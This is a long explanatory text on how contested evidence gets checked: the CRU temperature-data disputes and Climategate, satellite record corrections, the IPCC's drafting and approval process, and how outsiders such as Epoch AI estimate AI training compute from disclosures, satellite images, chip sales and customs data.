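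In October 2021 WMO replaced the resolution with a unified data policy covering weather, climate, water, oceans and ice. Members must now share "core" data free of charge and with no conditions on use, and should also share "recommended" data. WMO cannot punish a country that fails to comply, but open sharing is now the default. The policy came into force 26 years after the compromise and well after the worst dispute over temperature data.

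### The requests that CRU refused

CRU began assembling its land record in 1978 and published a full station list with the first version in 1986. It did not publish a list of about 1,000 stations it added later. From 2002, critics repeatedly asked which stations it was using, and some also wanted the readings.

CRU had obtained some of its data under agreements with national weather services, which it said barred it from sharing the data. When critics asked to see the agreements, CRU could find only a few and said it might have lost others in office moves. The Register's *ICO orders release of (mostly useless) weather station data* (2011) reported that CRU had also sent data to researchers at Georgia Tech while refusing the same data to others, which made the restrictions look selective.

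Some of the reluctance to share the data had little to do with contracts. In February 2005 Phil Jones, who led the work, wrote to a colleague about a possible freedom of information request for the station data: "I think I'll delete the file rather than send to anyone". In 2007 the university refused a formal request, saying the raw data was already public, but didn't say which stations CRU had used. It released the list of 4,138 stations that October, after an appeal.

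In November 2009, someone published about 1,000 of CRU's emails without permission, a few weeks before the UN climate summit in Copenhagen. Critics seized on phrases such as "hide the decline", which concerned a graph of past temperatures estimated from tree rings rather than measured by thermometers. The university commissioned an inquiry led by Muir Russell, a former civil servant.

Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010), in *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review*, tested whether CRU could have hidden or manipulated the thermometer record. They downloaded station data from two public archives and wrote their own program in less than two days, without any information from CRU. They produced one series from adjusted data and two from unadjusted data, and all three closely matched CRU's curve.

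The team concluded that CRU had been unable to withhold the raw data or tamper with it, and that its adjustments had no significant effect on the global trend. CRU itself had adjusted data from only 298 of the 4,138 stations. The exercise did not show that the record was right, because a flaw shared by all the data would have affected every curve. Russell and colleagues also said explicitly that they were not judging the science.

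They were much harsher about how CRU had treated its critics, calling its responses to reasonable requests "unhelpful and defensive". Even with the published station list, they could match only 90% of the stations to one of the main public archives. They also found evidence that emails might have been deleted to make them unavailable if someone later requested them, and judged the tree-ring graph misleading because its makers had not explained how they cut off and joined the data.

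Jonathan Jones, a physicist at Oxford, asked for the data that CRU had sent to Georgia Tech. The University of East Anglia, where CRU is based, argued that the data was already available, and that releasing it would harm international relations, intellectual property and the interests of the weather services. In *University of East Anglia (Decision Notice) FER0282488* (2011), the UK's Information Commissioner rejected all of these grounds. The university had one month to hand over the data, according to Research Professional News (2011).

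In July 2011 CRU published the readings from more than 5,000 stations. It left out 19 in Poland, whose weather service had refused permission. The release did not change the global curve, which is unsurprising since much of the data was already public. For years CRU had defended a restriction that protected very little and gave people a reason to think it was hiding something.

### A sceptic builds another record

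Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted the existing records. The Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation, then the largest private donor to his Berkeley Earth project, gave it $150,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Berkeley scientists’ climate data review puts them at center of national debate*. The Koch brothers had made their money in oil and funded campaigns against climate regulation. Berkeley Earth's *Financial Support* also lists the US Department of Energy and a fund created by Bill Gates.

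The project addressed common complaints that other groups used too few stations and that people had too much influence over the adjustments. It used 36,866 station records (Mosher and Hausfather, 2012). When a computer detected a break in a record, such as one caused by a station move, it cut the record in two instead of correcting it. The computer cut each record 3.9 times on average, which produced about 180,000 fragments. The project then estimated the temperature history that best fitted all the fragments.

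From about 1875 onwards, the result closely matched the land records from NASA, NOAA and CRU. In 2012, Muller announced that he was a "converted skeptic" and that humans were almost entirely responsible for the warming (Common Dreams, 2012). His acceptance that the world had warmed rested on a strong test of the temperature record, but attributing the warming to humans required further evidence, because temperature readings alone can't show what caused it.

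Berkeley Earth did not persuade everyone who had wanted a new record. Anthony Watts, who runs a popular sceptical blog, wrote in March 2011 that he would accept the project's result even if it proved him wrong. When the first results came out that October, he disputed the method and objected to their release before peer review.

### Errors in the satellite records

Satellites offered a check that did not depend on weather stations. Since late 1978, they have measured microwaves emitted by oxygen in the air, and the strength of these microwaves depends on the air's temperature. The measurements cover a thick layer of the atmosphere, not the surface. Researchers have to join the data from a series of satellites and correct for changes in their orbits.

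John Christy and Roy Spencer at the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) produced the first long satellite temperature series in 1990. It showed little warming, and sceptics cited it for years as evidence against the surface records. In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel, of the company Remote Sensing Systems (RSS), found that the UAH series did not account for the satellites gradually sinking. UAH combined readings taken at different angles, and the loss of height altered those angles in a way that looked like cooling. Correcting for this effect changed the trend for 1979–1995 from −0.05°C to +0.07°C per decade.

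The satellites' orbits also drift, so one that first passes over a place in the early afternoon may pass over it in the evening several years later, when the air near the ground is cooler. Unless researchers correct for the change in hour, it will show up as a false trend. In 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz found that UAH's correction had the wrong sign in the tropics. Christy and Spencer accepted the criticism and published a revised series, in which the trend since 1978 rose from about 0.09°C to 0.12°C per decade.

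In 2017 Mears and Wentz improved RSS's correction for the same drift, which raised the trend in its lower-atmosphere series for 1979–2016 from 0.13°C to 0.17°C per decade. UAH's revision two years earlier had lowered its trend. The dispute continues, and it is not simply between sceptics and everyone else. Hausfather's review of 2025 found that RSS shows warming similar to that at the surface, while UAH and a third series, from NOAA, show considerably less in recent years.

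The two teams found mistakes because they worked from the same raw satellite data and published enough of their methods for a rival to identify which step caused a difference in results. But they could not determine from open data how an old satellite had behaved in orbit, and competent groups can keep disagreeing for decades when no independent measurement exists.

### What openness settled

Among researchers, open data largely settled whether adjustments or the choice of stations had created the warming trend on land. Russell's team, Berkeley Earth and the established groups made different choices and got nearly the same curve. Open data also helped outsiders find errors. In 2007 Stephen McIntyre, a retired mining consultant and one of CRU's most persistent critics, noticed a jump in NASA's US temperatures after 2000. NASA's correction lowered recent US figures by about 0.15°C but barely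 changed the global average. NASA published its computer code soon afterwards. Volunteers then rewrote the program in Python, a more widely used language, and NASA GISS's *GISS Surface Temperature Analysis* now points readers to their version.

Openness did much less to end accusations of fraud. The Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group critical of climate policy, published Montford's *Climategate Inquiries*, which attacked the inquiries into the emails. In 2015, when anyone could already download both the raw and the adjusted data, the journalist Christopher Booker again accused climate scientists of falsifying the record through adjustments. Rohde, Hausfather and Mosher (2015), in *Berkeley Earth*, replied that they had automated their adjustments partly to answer such suspicions.

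The same year, NOAA revised its sea temperatures and found faster recent warming than its earlier version had shown. Lamar Smith, the Republican who chaired the science committee of the US House of Representatives, subpoenaed the scientists' internal emails, although NOAA had already made the data and methods public. Hausfather and colleagues resolved the scientific question in 2017 by building separate series from buoys, satellites and floating instruments, none of which needed the disputed ship corrections. NOAA's new version matched these series better than its old one did. The Met Office's series had underestimated recent warming, and its next version was closer.

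Smith wanted to know what the scientists had said to each other, which temperature data could not show. Critics who doubt researchers' motives can always ask for more information, but since the data became public, they have not produced a credible global surface temperature record that doesn't show the warming.

Governments that distrust one another can also compare their own figures. WMO's average for 2025 included a Chinese series for the first time, alongside American, European and Japanese ones. The Chinese series showed warming of 1.39°C for the year, the same figure as NASA's.

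## How the IPCC turns research into text that governments accept

Open data lets a sceptical scientist check a temperature curve, but few ministers have the time or training to do that or to read thousands of papers on what the curve means. The IPCC's authors read the research for them and write reports of 2,000 to 3,000 pages. Governments then negotiate a summary of a few dozen pages. The process is slow and often bad-tempered, and it gives governments several chances to influence the text.

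### From outline to approved summary

The physical science report of the Sixth Assessment came out in August 2021, more than four years after work on it began. In May 2017, experts met in Addis Ababa to draft an outline, a step known as scoping. The Panel's member governments agreed to the outline that September. Governments therefore help decide which questions a report will address before the writing begins.

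Governments and observer organisations next nominate authors. Scientists whom the Panel has elected to lead the work choose among the nominees, so a government can nominate a sympathetic scientist but cannot appoint one. There are usually five or six nominations for every place, according to *Background material* for two IPCC workshops (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026). The Seventh Assessment, now under way, has 664 authors and review editors.

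The authors meet four times, for a week each. Outside experts comment on the first full draft. Experts and governments then comment on the second draft, which comes with a draft of the Summary for Policymakers. Governments comment on the summary once more before the final meeting. The 2021 report drew 78,007 comments. Authors must answer each comment by accepting it or giving a reason for rejecting it, and two or three review editors per chapter check that they have done so. The IPCC publishes the comments and replies, so critics can see how the authors responded to an objection.

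In its procedures, the IPCC (2013) distinguishes acceptance from approval. Governments accept the long report as comprehensive and balanced without going through it line by line, but they must approve the summary in detail. A sentence appears on a screen, delegates propose changes, and a smaller group works on it separately if they cannot agree. A government can weaken or block a sentence, but it should not be able to insert a claim that contradicts the evidence, because the authors can reject wording that the chapters do not support.

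Governments can still remove a good deal by blocking text. In Berlin in April 2014, they cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary on ways to limit climate change. Some middle-income countries feared that others would use the figures to demand more from them. The same material stayed in the full public report, but without the governments' line-by-line endorsement. *Politics of approval*, a scholarly study of these sessions, describes them as the place where political struggle within the IPCC is most visible. Governments also influence the report earlier, when they elect the scientific leaders and agree on the outline.

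If the approved summary no longer quite matches the long report, the authors may adjust the report, a step the IPCC calls "trickle-back". Such changes can look suspicious. After a meeting in Madrid in November 1995, the climate scientist Ben Santer revised a chapter on the causes of warming in response to comments from governments and reviewers. Writing in the Wall Street Journal, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the IPCC of deceiving the public. The IPCC's leaders replied that its rules required the revisions.

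Archiving the data is the newest part of the procedure. The IPCC's website provides the data behind tables and figures, and centres supported by several governments hold the rest. But Skea and colleagues acknowledge that the group in charge of archiving did not fully carry out its mandate during the Sixth Assessment, and they call the Seventh the first full test.

### What "very likely" means

Two scientists who both call something "probable" may have very different odds in mind. The IPCC therefore gives its authors two scales, set out in a 2010 guidance note.

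Confidence describes how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among studies as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Skea and colleagues explain that evidence is generally stronger when several independent lines of high-quality work agree.

Likelihood is the probability that something has happened or will happen. Authors normally state it only for findings in which they have high or very high confidence.

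| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The probability ranges for the IPCC's likelihood terms overlap because "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, with no upper limit. Authors use judgement to choose a term. When 90% of climate model results fall within a range, they have sometimes called that range only "likely", because all the models might share the same mistake.

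Readers do not always interpret the words as intended. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they thought such sentences expressed. Their answers tended to be closer to 50% than the official scale, but came nearer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numbers as well as the words.

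### Six verdicts on human influence

The scales make it possible to follow one finding through six assessments.

| Year | What the report concluded |
|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming matched what models predicted, but natural variability could also explain it |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases were likely to have caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years |
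| 2007 | Greenhouse gases were very likely to have caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century |
| 2013 | Human influence was extremely likely to have been the dominant cause over the same period |
| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land |

The 1990 report also said that unequivocal detection was unlikely for a decade or more. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a stronger statement, and delegates considered many adjectives before settling on "discernible".

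The IPCC's wording became firmer because the evidence grew stronger. The planet kept warming until natural variability could no longer explain the change. Researchers also found that the upper atmosphere cooled while the lower atmosphere warmed, as physicists expect when greenhouse gases increase, whereas a brighter sun would have heated both. Corrections to the satellite records removed much of their apparent conflict with surface thermometers.

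The claims in the table differ, however. In 2021, "unequivocal" applies only to the statement that humans have caused warming, which is weaker than saying that they caused most of it. The same report estimated that people had warmed the planet by 1.07°C between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019, with a likely range of 0.8°C to 1.3°C. The observed warming was 1.06°C, so the best estimate attributes essentially all of it to people. Governments that depend on oil exports approved that text along with the other governments.

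### A budget for carbon dioxide

Besides knowing that people cause the warming, negotiators need to know how much more carbon dioxide people can emit. The Sixth Assessment offered a simple rule for estimating this. Each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide raises the global temperature by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. The warming depends on the total emitted over time, and the date of the emissions hardly matters.

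This near-proportional relationship comes from effects that roughly cancel out. Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, because the gas already there absorbs much of the infrared radiation at the wavelengths it absorbs most strongly. But as emissions accumulate, the land and ocean take up a smaller share of them, so a larger share stays in the air. The ocean also draws heat away from the surface less effectively.

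Suppose governments were willing to accept another 0.2°C of warming from carbon dioxide:

0.2 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 = about 440 billion tonnes

The Global Carbon Project expects total emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, including those from deforestation. At that rate the budget would last about ten years on the best estimate. The budget's likely range is 320 to 740 billion tonnes, which would last roughly seven to seventeen years.

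A budget for a temperature limit must also allow for causes of warming other than carbon dioxide. Forster (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put human-induced warming at 1.37°C in 2025. That leaves 0.13°C before 1.5°C, or about 290 billion tonnes by the simple rule. But the published budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C is about 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, or three years of current emissions, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025*. The difference, equivalent to about 0.07°C, mainly allows for future warming from gases such as methane, and from cleaner air, since some pollution reflects sunlight.

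The budget may run out before the temperature passes 1.5°C. At the current rate of 0.27°C a decade that Forster reports, human-induced warming would reach that limit around 2030. The budget runs out sooner because it allows for future warming from other causes.

Because warming is so close to the limit, the largest uncertainty in the remaining carbon budget is how much warming has already happened. An error of only 0.1°C in the estimate of past warming would change the budget by about 220 billion tonnes, which is more than what remains. Disagreement between temperature records about the nineteenth century therefore matters much more for the budget than for the warming trend. The Sixth Assessment estimated that uncertainty about past warming could change the budget by 550 billion tonnes in either direction. Different assumptions about cuts in methane and other pollutants could shift it by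 another 220 billion.

The 1.5°C budget has also changed between reports. In 2018, better methods added about 300 billion tonnes to it. The Sixth Assessment then estimated 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C, or 300 billion for an 83% chance. People emitted roughly 250 billion tonnes over the next six years, which would have left 250 billion of the larger budget. Newer estimates account for the rest of the fall to 130 billion.

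Science cannot determine which odds to accept or how to share the remaining budget. The choice between an even chance and 83% changed the 2020 budget by 200 billion tonnes. Dividing what remains equally per person favours India, while dividing it by current emissions favours the United States, and governments have never agreed on a formula. But the rule did give them a simpler target of about zero net carbon dioxide emissions, because if warming depends on the running total, it will continue until emissions reach that level.

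### What the reports did for the treaties

IPCC reports may have helped produce treaties. The first assessment came out in 1990, and that December the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate convention. Governments signed the convention in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. It committed them to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate but set no binding limits on emissions, which the United States opposed.

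Governments agreed in Berlin in April 1995 to negotiate emissions cuts for industrial countries, months before the IPCC finished its second assessment. The report still helped those who wanted binding targets, and the United States cited the science when it endorsed such targets in 1996. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut their emissions by about 5% from 1990 levels. But the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 that July against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the US economy, and the United States never ratified Kyoto.

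The 1.5°C limit was a political goal before the IPCC assessed it. Small island states had campaigned for it for years. The Paris Agreement of 2015 adopted it as a limit to pursue, and governments then asked the IPCC what meeting it would require. The resulting report, published in October 2018, found that in pathways with little or no overshoot of 1.5°C, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

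Those two numbers spread quickly. Within days the UK government asked its official climate advisers to reconsider the country's target, and it wrote net zero by 2050 into law the following June. The Glasgow Climate Pact of 2021 repeated both the 45% cut and net zero around mid-century. But two months after the report appeared, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" it. Their representatives had approved its summary in October, but that approval did not commit them to acting on its findings.

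Emissions have kept growing for most of the IPCC's history. The Global Carbon Project projects 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels this year, about two-thirds more than in 1990. Shared evidence has not been enough to stop this growth, though emissions might have risen faster without the IPCC's reports.

Daniel Sarewitz argued in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) that nature is so complicated that each side in a dispute can find respectable facts to support its position. Research can then prolong an argument that is really about values. The climate negotiations only partly support this. Assessment did narrow the argument, because most governments stopped disputing the cause of warming, but they kept fighting over who should pay.

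The economist Scott Barrett emphasises a different obstacle, which is that every country gains if others cut emissions, whether or not it does so itself. Agreeing about the science does not remove the temptation to leave the cuts to others. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how far better evidence could help. Groups of ten people played a game for real money and could avoid a large shared loss if their contributions reached a threshold. Most groups succeeded when they knew the exact threshold, but they failed when it could lie anywhere within a wide range. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made much less difference.

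The experiment suggests that evidence helps most when it identifies a definite threshold that everyone wants to avoid crossing. The carbon budget does not provide one, because its margins of error are wide and damage increases gradually on both sides of 1.5°C. The IPCC's influence is easier to see in the choice of targets than in whether countries met them.

### Whether consensus understates the risk

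A text that so many authors and governments must accept could easily end up too mild. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They compared earlier projections with later observations and found that scientists had often underestimated changes, including sea level rise and the loss of Arctic sea ice.

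Sea level shows how this can happen. The 2007 assessment projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because researchers did not know how to estimate it. The report disclosed the omission, but many readers remembered only the range, which in effect counted the acceleration as zero.

Brysse and colleagues attributed the bias mainly to scientists' professional habits. Researchers value restraint and fear a reputation for alarmism, so they demand more evidence for dramatic claims than for others. If that is right, ending government approval would not remove the bias, and a body such as the UN's AI panel, whose reports need no such approval, could have it too.

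The evidence for a general bias is mixed, however. In 1990 the IPCC projected warming of about 0.3°C a decade if emissions continued unchecked. The planet then warmed by roughly 0.2°C a decade, partly because some greenhouse gases increased less than the IPCC had assumed. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the temperatures that followed, and 14 did once the researchers accounted for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences. They found no general tendency to underestimate warming.

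The IPCC has also overstated climate risks. Its 2007 report on climate impacts stated that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, a claim with no sound basis. The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010, and the outside review that followed led to the last major revision of its procedures.

Later reports discussed unlikely but severe outcomes more openly. The 2021 assessment gave a likely sea level rise of up to about one metre by 2100, and added that the IPCC could not rule out a rise approaching two metres if emissions were very high. This answers much of the criticism about sea level, but only if readers look beyond the central estimate. The most uncertain risks are still the easiest to leave out of a short summary.

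### The fight over the seventh assessment

Governments currently disagree about when the next reports should appear. Under the Paris Agreement, they review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", and the next one ends at a climate conference in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three main reports finished by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, as Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. These five countries say a slower schedule would protect scientific rigour and allow wider participation.

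Their argument has some merit, since developing countries have fewer experts to review thousands of pages. According to Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, the authors started work only after they were selected in August 2025, which leaves less than three years under the fastest schedule. But a delay would also let governments review their targets without an up-to-date assessment of how to cut emissions.

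A meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth in a row to end without an agreed timetable, although delegates had narrowed the choice to four options. All four would deliver the physical science report in April or May 2028 and the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions in July at the earliest. The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, so even the fastest option would deliver those two reports too late for that phase, though in time for the political decisions at the end of the year.

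The same meeting failed to agree a budget, and scientists working on the reports warned of a funding crunch in an open letter (Berwyn, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*, 2026). Governments agreed the 2027 budget at an online session that ended on 4 December, but put off talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, said that work could continue, but "under very difficult conditions". Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned in April that finishing all the reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026 (Carbon Brief, *Q&A* on the Addis Ababa meeting, 2026). Because the Panel works by consensus, a few governments can delay a report without disputing its contents.

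The United States was not among the governments trying to settle the matter. On 7 January 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum ordering federal agencies to withdraw from the IPCC and the UN climate convention (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). The IPCC has no formal exit procedure, so a country leaves by no longer taking part. The US government had already missed a plenary session in March 2025, for the first time since 1988, and NASA had ended its contract for the staff supporting the group that assesses ways to cut emissions.

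The loss of US funding is serious. The United States has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, some $67 million, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal. It paid nothing in 2025. But American scientists are still taking part. The Seventh Assessment has 55 authors from US institutions, and universities and charities have been raising money for their travel. Unless the US government returns, it will have no say over the summaries those authors help to write, but it also won't have endorsed them.

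## Public estimates of the computing power behind AI

The IPCC had long observational records to assess. The closest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of its inputs: the computing power used to train each model, the chips that companies have bought and the data centres that house them. Epoch AI publishes most of these series. Its database of AI models now has 3,731 entries, many with notes on how staff arrived at the figures.

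People outside an AI company cannot directly measure the computing power used in a training run, so they start with what the developer has disclosed. If it has disclosed nothing, they look for evidence in satellite images, building permits, company accounts and press reports.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Anyone who knows the size of a model and of its training data can estimate how many operations the training took. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and tokens are the words and parts of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, which makes six in all:

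training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The alternative is to start from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical top speed that a training run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as the typical utilisation for large runs. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because it usually has to guess the utilisation.

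Meta disclosed enough about Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, for Epoch AI to use both methods. The model has 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, so the first method gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta also reported 1.72 million hours of chip time, on chips with a top speed of about 312 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the second method gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The results differ by about 9%, and would match at a utilisation of 43.5%.

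For most frontier models, outsiders have less to go on. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% utilisation. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 = about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Now suppose an outsider knows only that the company used between 15,000 and 30,000 chips, at a utilisation between 30% and 50%. The estimate could then range from 3.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The top of that range is more than three times the bottom, and the outsider may also be unsure of the chip type and the training time. At the frontier, training compute grows threefold in roughly eight months.

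It has also become harder to decide what a figure for training compute should include. Developers now put much more computing power into post-training, the refinement of a model after it has learned from its main dataset. An estimate based only on the size of the model and that dataset will miss this. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the drop between those two OpenAI models largely to a shift towards post-training. It adds that GPT-5 probably took more computing power to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research computing went on experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. A data series based on final runs therefore leaves out much of the computing power a company uses to make progress.

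The unit of computing power has also changed slightly. Developers have moved to less precise arithmetic, which chips can do faster, and Epoch AI counts all operations equally, whatever their precision.

### When companies disclose nothing

If a developer reveals neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it, researchers can, as a last resort, estimate the computing power used in training from the model's benchmark scores. They fit a curve to the scores of models whose training computing power is known, then use it to estimate how much a model with a given score probably needed. Epoch AI did this for 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method is partly circular, so anyone studying how computing power affects benchmark scores has to leave these estimates out. It will also overestimate the computing power used by a developer that has found an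 unusually efficient way to train.

Epoch AI labels each record by its margin of error, at 90% confidence. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 of the true value, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. The label reflects the least certain of the model's compute, parameter count and dataset size. GPT-4 is labelled "Speculative" because the estimate relies on second-hand reports of OpenAI's hardware and training time. Epoch AI's *AI Models* adds that some figures come from leaks, and it marks speculative ones with a question mark on its graph.

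These margins are so wide that a speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP could mean anything from 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶. When the estimate is copied into a slide without its label as speculative, it looks as reliable as a carbon dioxide reading from Mauna Loa.

Of the 3,731 models in the database, 1,429 (38%) have a disclosed or estimated figure for training compute. Epoch AI has a utilisation figure for only 2%. Many of the models without a compute figure are minor or academic, so their missing figures matter less than those for frontier models. Stanford HAI cautions that comparisons between American and Chinese models in recent years are uncertain because the US models "have not directly reported their training compute".

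*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers the flagship models of 13 companies. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, had disclosed the compute used in the final training run. The other 11 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, had not. Developers have therefore disclosed this figure for almost none of the recent frontier models.

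The rest are harder to divide into estimated and unknown. Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top five by training compute when it was released. A model with no estimate can't be ranked, so readers can't tell from the dataset's list of frontier models how many are missing.

The largest parameter counts reported for AI models have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI explains that the leading companies have stopped reporting the figure, so the series probably understates real growth. Temperature records had a similar problem when they left out much of the Arctic.

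### Counting fans from orbit

Data centres are much easier to observe than training runs. A large one covers a huge site, takes about two years to build and gives off so much heat that its cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its staff use satellite images to estimate the number of chips in a data centre. They find sites through news reports, permits and company announcements, and buy high-resolution images of them. They look for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electricity substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Then they count the fans and estimate how much heat the cooling equipment can remove, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so cooling capacity indicates roughly how much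 power the site can supply to them.

The last step is to divide that power by what each chip needs. If each chip draws 1.2 kilowatts and the supporting hardware adds 74% to that, a site that can supply 100 megawatts to its computing equipment has room for about 48,000 chips. Staff often have to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

Staff can check the images against permits. Diesel generators pollute the air, so companies normally need a permit that states the number and size of the generators they will install. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the cooling model gave 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers, almost exactly what a permit implied. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources put each building at between 139 and 190 megawatts, and staff settled on 147.

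Epoch AI believes that 80% of its estimates of computing power demand, in megawatts, are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They are far more accurate than its estimates for most undisclosed training runs, but some have been badly wrong. Its staff once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's sites pose another difficulty because their standard design has no obvious fans on the outside.

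404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that in November 2025 the database covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46%, although the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, where many local governments put permits online.

Satellites cannot show how a company uses its chips. The largest known site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts its capacity at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, the whole site could do about 9 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, 18 times the estimate for Grok 4. But SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, and chips that answer users' questions look the same from above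 as chips that train a model. The calculation therefore gives an upper limit on a training run there but cannot show whether one took place.

### Chip sales, accounts and customs records

Investors get some information that researchers do not. The Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their listing documents showed how much they spent on computing for research and development. Epoch AI compared this spending with the estimated cost of their final training runs. OpenAI has disclosed the total electrical capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

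Chip sales give a total for the whole industry. By January 2026 companities had bought more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* notes that sellers often keep exact sales private, so Epoch AI relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates. The total sets an upper limit on computing power use, because developers together cannot have used more than their chips could supply. Comparing developers' claims with this limit is a little like checking national emissions reports against the carbon dioxide in the air, but the limit is far too high to test a claim about any one model.

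Customs records offer a sharper check because two governments record the same shipment. In 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics often disagree for more ordinary reasons, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling, but it could be found without any company's cooperation.

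### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI gave these growth rates in November 2026:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | since 2020 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | not stated |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 |

Stanford HAI estimates that the world's total AI chip capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, reaching 17.1 million H100-equivalents. This does not conflict with the rate in the table, which covers only newly sold chips after the boom of 2023, when quarterly sales were growing about sixfold a year.

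Estimates of growth over several years are much more certain than the estimate for any one model. Training compute for frontier models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, or about fivefold a year. Even if the earliest estimate were three times too high and the latest three times too low, the true rate would be about sevenfold a year. Over a single year, a threefold error in one estimate could make fivefold growth look like anything from less than twofold to fifteenfold. The data is weakest for the past year, which governments deciding whether to act now would most like to know about.

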